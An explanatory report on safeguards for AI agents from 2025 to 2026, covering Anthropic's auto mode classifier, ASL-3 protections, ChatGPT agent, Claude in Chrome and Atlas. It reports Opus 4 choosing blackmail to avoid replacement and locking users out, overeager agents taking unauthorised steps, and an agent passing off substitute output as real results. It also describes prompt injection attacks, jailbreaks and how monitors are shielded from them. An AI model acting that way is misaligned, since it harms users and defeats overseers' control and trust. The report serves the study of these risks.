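Anthropic attributed these accidents to an "overeager" model. Claude understood the user's goal but took unauthorised steps to reach it. In another case, a user asked Claude to cancel "my job" on a shared cluster. Claude found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else. None of these cases involved an attacker, and a rule about files or networks would not have helped, because the same action would have been correct if the user had asked for it.

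Anthropic published no rate for such accidents, so the examples show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often a typical user should expect one. OpenAI's 2026 system cards also include tests of accidental data destruction. These tests measure how well a model has learned in training to avoid the mistake, which matters most to users who have turned off the outer safeguards.

### Automatic approval

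In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which classifiers take over most approvals from the user. Claude can read files and edit those in the project without a check, because the user can undo the edits. A classifier, itself a language model, checks almost every other action before Claude takes it, including terminal commands and requests to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it at length and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops Claude and alerts the user.

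Anthropic limited the classifier's input so that an attack on the agent would not also mislead its monitor, a danger Shavit and colleagues had raised. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files Claude has read or Claude's own explanations. Text on a hostile page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and Claude's explanations cannot influence its decisions. A separate program scans incoming material for injections and warns Claude about them. With this limited input, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If Claude tries to delete a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked up the name or made it up.

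Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its own employees, on real cases of overeager behaviour and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Measure | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Anthropic chose to block one harmless action in 250 rather than keep the stricter setting, which would have blocked roughly one in 12. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

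In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A request to "clean up" a pull request, for instance, does not clearly authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt. It recommended the mode to people who would otherwise skip the prompts.

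On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. By then it was comparing the classifier with ordinary users instead of careful ones, and it had much more evidence than in March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety group, had spent two weeks attacking the classifier, which missed 12% of Apollo's attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so it had probably done more than patch the known cases.

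Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less reliable. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not asked for, against 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and people doing delicate work may prefer to approve each step, so the difference could come partly from the type of work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions and relies on a model to grade the severity of each case.

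Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of Codex. The newest Claude models averaged an attack success rate of 0.09% with no extra safeguards, so the models' own resistance explains almost all of the result, and the test provides little evidence about auto mode itself. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since updated its approval mode, which could change the comparison.

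In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. It still advised programmers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Criminal and state misuse

Prompts, sandboxes and classifiers of this kind mainly protect users from their own agents. They do little when the user is the attacker and approves every step. To limit this misuse, developers rely on training models to refuse and on monitoring for abuse. OpenAI trained cloud Codex to refuse requests to develop malicious software, but wanted it to help with legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as programming the core of an operating system.

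In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort money from them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In November it disclosed a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It also reported that Claude had sometimes invented login details or exaggerated its findings, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could do little to check the estimate.

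Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases. In November it also defended its decision to keep developing and releasing models that people could misuse on this scale, arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. Someone who can find a weakness in a system can repair it as well as exploit it, and Anthropic expected sophisticated attacks to happen anyway. Its investigators had used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the November case.

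The argument is sound about the abilities themselves, but attackers and defenders do not benefit equally from them. Defenders have to find and repair many weaknesses, often in old systems that are hard to switch off, and an attacker needs only one of them. Several of the August victims provided essential public services, and such organisations may be slow to adopt new defensive tools. Anthropic gave no measurement of whether Claude had prevented more harm than it had enabled.

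A company can make a model useful to defenders without giving everyone the same access. Anthropic later created a Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals access to advanced abilities with fewer blocks. But vetting may exclude small organisations and independent researchers. Anthropic can point out that it discovered both campaigns because Claude runs on its servers, whereas attackers who use a freely downloadable model leave the developer no record of their activity.

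OpenAI had rated Operator Low for cybersecurity. In February 2026, it launched a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it treated as High, its first launch under that cybersecurity rating. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

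## Agents on models under stricter safeguards, May to July 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce computer use on a model that needed only ASL-2 safeguards. By the summer of 2025, the most capable agents no longer met that condition. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which could operate a computer and work on code for long periods, under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as if it might help a novice make a biological weapon. Neither company had established that its model was this dangerous, but they could not rule it out. Both companies published results that give some idea of how well their earlier agents had prepared them to release agents that needed stricter safeguards.

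### Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3

Anthropic requires ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below that threshold in February but had improved at related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next and most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before its policy required them and to start refining them in practice.

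The second reason resembles Anthropic's case for releasing computer use early, but an early start was easier to justify for ASL-3. Putting strong safeguards on a model that may not need them mainly costs money and blocks some legitimate questions. Giving a model a new ability exposes people to new harms, even if the model is weak.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial of how much the models would help an attacker. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, which averaged 25% without Claude, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, about 2.5 times the score without Claude.

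Anthropic had judged that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's multiple was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out ASL-3. The groups were also small. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way for both the control group and the Opus group, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3 at the extremes of those margins. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, which suggests that even the best-assisted group was some way from a workable weapon.

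Opus 4 also scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, counting its best result in five attempts. Anthropic treated a score above 0.8 as evidence of ASL-3 capability and a score below 0.5 as evidence against it. Several outside testers told the company that Opus 4's behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

Anthropic called the decision provisional and said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 after more tests. Its newer models still have similar protections. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2026 with the same safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

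### What the new protections cover

ASL-3 has one set of measures against misuse and another against theft. The main measure against misuse is a pair of language models used as classifiers. They monitor what users send and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful information as it appears. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations.

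The classifiers mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get a model to ignore its restrictions across many questions. They were not meant to stop someone looking up a single well-known fact, because Anthropic's biosecurity advisers thought an attacker would need help with a long, error-prone process. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks, so it offered rewards for reporting them, paid for monitoring of forums and black markets, and planned to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

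The measures against theft protect the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy without safeguards. Anthropic used more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are very large, stealing them under this limit would take a long time, which would give the company longer to notice.

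At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic stated that its ASL-3 measures against misuse "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The ASL-3 designation therefore gave an agent's user no extra protection against everyday dangers such as mistaken purchases and hostile web pages.

### Computer use and prompt injection in Claude Opus 4

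Anthropic relied on separate safeguards for those dangers. It trained the new models to recognise injections and added detection systems that could halt Claude when they detected one. It then tested computer use on about 600 scenarios involving coding platforms, web browsers and tasks such as managing email. It reported the share of attacks prevented, and the remainder is the attack success rate.

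| Model | Safety level | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ASL-2 | 26% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 | 31% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | 29% | 11% |

The safeguards more than halved the number of successful attacks on every model. Without them, the models showed no clear progress in resisting attacks. Willison noticed that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done slightly better than Opus 4 without safeguards, although with 600 scenarios a three-point gap could be due to chance. He called an attack success rate of about one in ten "still really bad". There is no figure from October 2024 for comparison.

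A single rate can also understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic gave no figures for repeated attacks on Opus 4, but in February 2026 it published some for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, working through a visual interface. VentureBeat reports that one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

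Anthropic also tested whether Claude would carry out malicious requests on a computer. It adapted some test cases from abuse that its monitoring had found in earlier deployments. The new models engaged more deeply with ambiguous requests than earlier ones, and sometimes looked for a legitimate reason behind a malicious request. Anthropic responded with further training, revised instructions and more monitoring, but reported no refusal rate for computer use. For malicious coding requests, it reported that Opus 4 had a safety score of 88% without safeguards and close to 100% with them.

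Anthropic released Opus 4 with its first broad assessment of misalignment, which included findings about agents. When testers gave the model a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, and an instruction such as "take initiative", it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking the user out of a system or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In a fictional office scenario where it could only blackmail someone or accept being replaced, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its successor shared its values. Classifiers that look for weapons information would not stop either behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the model's behaviour was not a major new risk, because it found no consistent hidden aim and the extreme actions were rare outside such scenarios.

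### The launch of ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with deep research, a tool that searches many sources and writes a report. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), was that many requests people had made to Operator were better suited to deep research. Operator could not write detailed reports, and deep research could not log in to websites. OpenAI also gave the new agent a terminal for running code and let it read from connected services such as Gmail. A user could ask it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, or to brief them on the clients in their calendar.

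OpenAI acknowledged that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" than Operator's, because it had more tools and would reach more people. It described the launch as a beginning and promised regular improvements, but did not argue that release would make the technology safer. It limited Pro subscribers to 400 messages a month and most other paying users to 40. Enterprise and Edu customers got access on 8 August.

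### The evidence for a High biological rating

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains why the company treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached it. But its earlier models were already close, and OpenAI reasoned that small improvements could add up to move a model past the threshold, even if none looked important alone.

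One of those improvements appeared in World-Class Biology, a test that very experienced biologists wrote to cover expertise few scientists have. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, manually gave the agent ten questions from the test. These questions depended mainly on a thorough search of the literature, and o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, usually answered them wrongly. ChatGPT agent got four right, compared with o3's average of 1.5 over ten runs.

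With only ten questions, luck could explain part of the difference. If every question were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get at least four right about one time in 20. The choice of questions also favoured the agent, because SecureBio had picked ones that o3 tended to fail. If o3's average came from the same runs that guided this choice, it would underestimate o3's ability.

The agent's advantage was also limited to searching. It failed the 15 hard questions that SecureBio took from a virology test, as o3 had. It did worse than o3 on two other sets of questions, but during that testing it had apparently begun answering after a single short step of reasoning, so those scores are weak evidence of its ability.

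OpenAI asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each using a version of the agent trained not to refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields, perhaps by reducing days of reading to minutes. They also found that inexperienced people would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and that the agent's errors could delay a semi-experienced user by months.

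In another experiment, people with scientific training outside biology had an hour to answer detailed questions about producing either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. Those with ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5% on abrin, against 44.7% for those without it. On anthrax, the averages were 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations. The results are fairly good evidence against an effect of that size, but the study could have missed a smaller one.

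These results are not comparable with those of Anthropic's trial, although they look more reassuring. Anthropic measured what Claude could do with its safeguards removed, and gave people up to two days to write a plan. OpenAI used an hour-long quiz to test whether a novice could get dangerous help from the product as people would get it, with its safeguards in place.

### The biological safeguards

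OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical answers on biology that could serve either research or an attack. Two other models checked the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answer in every conversation. A fast classifier flagged anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model determined whether the user could see it. OpenAI also banned users who sought such help and said it might report extreme cases to the police.

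OpenAI published test results for each layer. Training alone produced safe responses to 87.9% of the prompts that experts with relevant doctorates wrote to defeat it. The fast classifier recognised 96.0% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard set. If the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the experts' prompts would get through all three. This is only a rough estimate because OpenAI tested the layers on different sets of examples. The true figure could be much higher against a skilled attacker, because a method that gets past one language model may well get past another.

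Outside testers found ways past ChatGPT agent's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three attacks that defeated some layers of the safeguards. It warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure. However, it thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

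### How the agent safeguards compared with Operator's

OpenAI ran several of the same tests on ChatGPT agent and on both versions of Operator.

| Desired behaviour | Operator, January model | Operator, May model | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation when needed | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Does not leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
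| Does not fetch and leak other data | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent was better than its immediate predecessor only at ignoring irrelevant instructions. It did worse in both tests of data theft, and it could now reach a user's email and documents through connected services. It also refused bank transfers and similar tasks less reliably. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases in these tests, so it is unclear which differences could be due to chance.

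Comparisons are safest within a row. The confirmation scores for the two Operator models are one to two points lower than those OpenAI had published earlier, so it must have changed the test or the scoring. The injection rates in the earlier Operator reports came from a different set of scenarios. Anthropic's 11% for Opus 4 came from a third set and included the effect of its detection systems. OpenAI's injection scores in this table are for the model alone. The finished product also had monitors and filters, but OpenAI published no results for them, although it had for Operator's monitor.

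For some of the new agent's other scores, the system card gives no Operator results to compare. In OpenAI's tests, the new agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. It resisted 99.5% of prompt injections in synthetic tests of its text browser. It also passed all eight manual tests of whether it would share private data by mistake, but a system that failed 30% of the time would pass all eight about once in 17 tries.

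OpenAI limited the agent's access to reduce the damage a successful attack could do. The terminal could use the network only to download images or certain datasets, such as official government statistics. At launch the agent could not use ChatGPT's memory, which stores details from a user's past conversations, so an attacker could not use the agent to steal those details. Watch mode returned for sensitive sites and stayed on for the rest of the task. Unlike training, the memory and network limits applied even if the model did not recognise an attack. OpenAI said it might revisit all three restrictions.

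A test of a released product showed why scores for the model alone are not enough. In July, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which was already public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a sophisticated attacker could, under some conditions, have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The flaws seemed useless until the experts combined them with an attack on the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

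### Outside assessments

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), a review in a newsletter on AI companies' safety practices, said that OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time, meaning that the company's case for safety depended on them working. OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. The reviewer judged OpenAI's tests and precautions similar in quality to those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and better than those of any other AI company.

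The reviewer accepted the High rating but questioned why it had not come sooner. In April, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI had never explained why that did not count as meaningful help. The reviewer also thought banned users could return under other accounts. Because OpenAI had fixed whatever the testers found, outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to find another attack.

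The reviewer complained that OpenAI gave only one paragraph on security, without details, and did not clearly say whether it had met its own High standard. The reviewer also thought the standard was so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Another complaint was that OpenAI made no claim about misalignment. It had tested earlier models for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, but apparently not this one. OpenAI did report one relevant incident among the biology results. When the agent could not run a specialist program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results.

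*OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, was more favourable. It credited OpenAI with taking precautions and contrasted the company with xAI, which had released Grok 4 that month without any safety information. Its author thought the UK institute's work was the first case of a government body directly making a model safer. But he was uneasy that the public depended on companies' goodwill for such precautions.

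Transformer quoted Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. His defence does not address whether outsiders can verify those safeguards. According to OpenAI's documents, the company kept a fuller internal report on its safeguards and left details out of the public version because they might help attackers. In September it also reported the UK institute's view that, by the end of their work together, a universal attack required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings along the way. This partly answers the doubt about how hard the next attack would be, but the institute had studied the biological safeguards, so its findings do not settle the complaints about security or misalignment.

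### A shrinking group of users

ChatGPT agent reached four million paying weekly users around its launch, The Information reported, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the project. That was about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying weekly users. A few months later, the agent had fewer than one million. OpenAI missed its goal of having 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users use the agent. It also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

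The source attributed this to people not knowing what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. Frequent confirmations and watch mode may also have discouraged some of them, but the report does not mention safeguards as a cause.

Even at the lower number, OpenAI could observe far more activity than any group of invited testers would produce. If each of a million users gave the agent one task a week, and an attack succeeded once in 100,000 tasks, about ten people a week would be affected. With four million users, it would be about 40. Rare failures therefore take longer to discover with a smaller audience, and a company still has to recognise each case among a million ordinary tasks.

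The users who stayed were probably also less typical than those who left. They had found a use for the agent and had time to learn its weaknesses, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a newcomer would respond to a confirmation request or a false alarm. Users who left after a few tries could show OpenAI why the product had disappointed them, but they had little chance to encounter the errors and attacks that appear only with regular use.

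## Agents in the user's own browser and desktop, August to December 2025

OpenAI ran Operator and ChatGPT agent in a browser on its own servers, and the agents could use only the accounts a user had signed in to there. In August 2025 Anthropic began testing an agent inside users' own Chrome browsers, and in October OpenAI released a browser for the user's computer with an agent built in. These agents could start work in accounts the user was already signed in to.

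Websites recognise a signed-in visitor by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores for the site and sends back with every request. Whoever controls the browser can therefore act as the account holder without knowing the password. This spares the user the repeated logins that made Operator so slow, but also removes the protection those logins gave. An email account is especially valuable to an attacker because many other services let people reset their passwords by email.

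Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading a page on another, so a malicious blog cannot read the bank account open in the next tab. An agent that can read and act on both pages gives an attacker a way around this rule. On the day OpenAI launched its browser, the security team at Brave, a competing browser maker, published attacks on two smaller AI browsers. Willison (2025) described one in which visiting a page was enough to make a browser called Fellou open the user's Gmail and leak private data. Brave warned that people signed in to a bank or an email provider could lose money or data just by asking such an agent to summarise a Reddit post.

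### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, an extension it later renamed Claude in Chrome, in late August 2025. It opened the pilot to 1,000 Max plan subscribers through a waiting list. Anthropic wanted trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

In *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, Anthropic called browser-using AI "inevitable" because so much work happens in browsers, and said the arrival of other browser agents made the safety work urgent. It argued that internal tests could not reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit or how malicious content appears in practice. It planned to train its classifiers and later models on examples from the pilot, and to share what it learned with developers building browser agents on its API.

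The claim of inevitability is a reason to work on browser safety, but not to release anything. The limits of internal testing do support a small trial, as they did for Operator. Anthropic had become more cautious since October 2024, when it opened computer use to developers generally.

Users chose which websites Claude could work on and could withdraw that permission at any time. Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Users could turn off most of these questions with an experimental "autonomous mode", which kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. Anthropic blocked Claude from some categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Blocking banks removed the most direct way for Claude to reach a user's money, but it could still work in email and on shopping sites, which often store customers'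 card details.

Anthropic attacked the extension with 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios, all in autonomous mode. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one attack that succeeded without the safeguards, a hostile email led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking.

That is a drop from about 29 successful cases to about 14. With so few cases, the true rate for similar attacks could plausibly be from 7% to 18%. The default mode asked for more confirmations, so it was probably safer than these figures suggest, but only if users read them.

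Anthropic also tested four types of attack that exploit parts of a web page people do not normally see. Its new safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic had designed the safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the result is weak evidence about attacks it had not thought of.

The company said 11.2% was an improvement on its existing computer use feature, which developers had been able to use for ten months. It still considered the browser agent unready for general release and wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero" first, but did not specify how close.

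### What ten attempts would do

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.112 and *n* = 10, this is 1 − 0.888¹⁰, or about 70%.

The attempts are probably not independent, because some attacks may work much more often than others. Suppose Claude always fell for 11.2% of the attacks and never for the others. Repeating a failed attack would then never work, so ten attempts with the same attack would succeed no more often than one. An attacker who changes the attack after each failure should do better, and one who learns from the failures might exceed 70%.

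Later tests measured the effect of repeated attempts. The security firm Gray Swan attacked Claude Opus 4.5 with prompt injections that The Decoder describes as "very strong" in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for two newer models on a benchmark that The Decoder also attributes to Gray Swan. The table compares these results, and the figures VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6, with the results expected if each attempt were independent.

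| Model attacked | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, visual interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

After 10 or 15 attempts, the measured success rates are only slightly below what independent attempts would produce. After 100 or more, they are far below it, probably because the model consistently resists the remaining cases. If the pilot version of Claude behaved similarly, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts would have been below 70% but far above 11.2%.

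Few attackers get ten attempts at the same person, but they can get ten attempts in total if ten users' agents visit one hostile page. Each success then reaches only one user.

### From the pilot to general release

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to Pro, Team and Enterprise customers on 18 December. It cited better resistance to prompt injection as one reason for the November expansion. Its new test used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported the share of all attacks that succeeded.

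| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from August | Safeguards from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the systems around the model. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 was no harder to attack than Sonnet 4, but the November safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks by about 80% or more for every model. Anthropic had improved the classifiers that scan web content before Claude acts on it, and the way the software steers Claude after a warning. It also used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages.

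The August safeguards look much weaker in the new test than they did at launch. In August they more than halved the number of successful attacks. This time they stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that worked on Sonnet 4 and about a twentieth of those that worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker that combines known techniques was evidently harder to stop than the original 123 cases.

The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is the success rate per attack, and each environment faced 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed at least once in about 76% of environments. If every attempt in a given environment had the same result, the attacker would succeed in only 1.4% of them. Anthropic did not publish the share of environments that the attacker broke into, which would better measure the danger from a persistent attacker. It acknowledged that a rate of about 1% "still represents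 meaningful risk".

By 2026 Anthropic was reporting much lower attack success rates. Its support page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a rate of less than 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 with its current safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that no attack from the test developed for the pilot succeeded against three newer models, even without classifiers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

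These results show progress against the attacks Anthropic tested, but a score of zero does not rule out failures. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible ones, the true failure rate could still be about 2%. No test set is a random sample of what attackers will do, because they choose their methods deliberately. The comparison with November 2025 is also imprecise, because Anthropic had since replaced the system that graded the attacks and begun letting the models reason before acting.

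### Why Anthropic's figures differ so much

Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain rates far above 0.08%, some for the same model. The figures for Opus 4.8 alone differ by a factor of almost 400.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.8 | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal test for the extension | Current safeguards | Under 0.08% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | One attempt | 0.5% |
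| Gray Swan's benchmark | Up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Evaluation in the Opus 5 system card | No safeguards, no extended thinking | 17.8% |
| Evaluation in the Opus 5 system card | No safeguards, extended thinking | 31.5% |

The lowest attack success rate is for the finished extension, and the highest are for the model by itself. In the extension, one classifier checks incoming content for injections and another checks each action before Claude takes it. These checks prevent harm from many attacks that would fool the model. Developers who build agents on the same model may not have these safeguards.

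Anthropic's internal test combines techniques that it already knows are effective, and a company can train its classifiers on techniques it knows. The 0.08% figure is therefore weak evidence about new kinds of attack, and Anthropic warns on the same page that novel attacks may emerge.

Some of the difference comes from how attacks are counted. Gray Swan's attack success rate for Opus 4.8 rises elevenfold on the same benchmark when the attacker gets 15 attempts. If Anthropic still counts individual attacks, as it did in November, a rate of 0.08% would give an attacker about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

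The success rate of attacks also depends heavily on the agent's working environment, so a developer could truthfully quote very different figures for the same model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a visual interface.

Even the ranking of models changes from one test to another. In the system card's evaluation without safeguards, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5, both with extended thinking, which has the model reason at length before it acts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5, at 2.6% within 15 attempts against 5.9%. Opus 5 did well on both tests, at 3.70% and 2.0%. A single attack success rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing an agent unless the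 test resembles the way the buyer will use the agent.

### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas, a Mac browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. Free and paying users worldwide could download it, and Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could try its agent mode in preview. Anthropic was still running its limited preview at the time, so OpenAI made an agent in the user's own browser available to far more people.

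In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), OpenAI justified the release by its usefulness and did not claim that releasing the agent would make agents safer. It argued that because people keep their work, tools and context in the browser, building ChatGPT into it would bring the company closer to "a true super-assistant". It also called the launch a step towards a future in which agents handle most of what people do on the web.

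OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions, or opening other programs and files on the computer. Users could import their saved passwords into Atlas, but according to the help page Willison quoted, the agent could not use them or the browser's stored form data. These limits make it harder for an attacker to take over the computer, but they do little to protect an email account that is already open.

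For such accounts, OpenAI relied on confirmations, watch mode and a new optional logged-out mode, in which the agent starts without access to any of the user's accounts. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "will not stop every attack" and told users to weigh the risks when deciding what information to give the agent.

Willison complained that OpenAI had said too little about how it dealt with prompt injection. The next day Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, posted a longer explanation, which Willison reproduced with his own comments in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected attackers to invest a lot of time and money in it. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, added overlapping safeguards, and built systems to detect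 attack campaigns and block them quickly.

Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for any task that did not need an account. He thought signed-in use was best for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping basket. OpenAI wanted people to eventually trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. Willison objected that an AI system, unlike a colleague, faces no social consequences for abusing that trust.

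Willison praised logged-out mode, and he liked the rapid response systems because OpenAI can watch for new attacks across all its users. He was less impressed by watch mode because, when he tried it on GitHub and a bank's website, Atlas kept working after he switched to another program. Stuckey had described a pause when the user leaves the browser tab, so switching programs may not have triggered it. This was one person's quick test, but it suggests that users could not easily tell when the safeguard applied.

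Fortune (2025) reported two days after the launch that several people had posted successful attacks on Atlas. The posts show that attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed against a typical user.

### Training against an automated attacker

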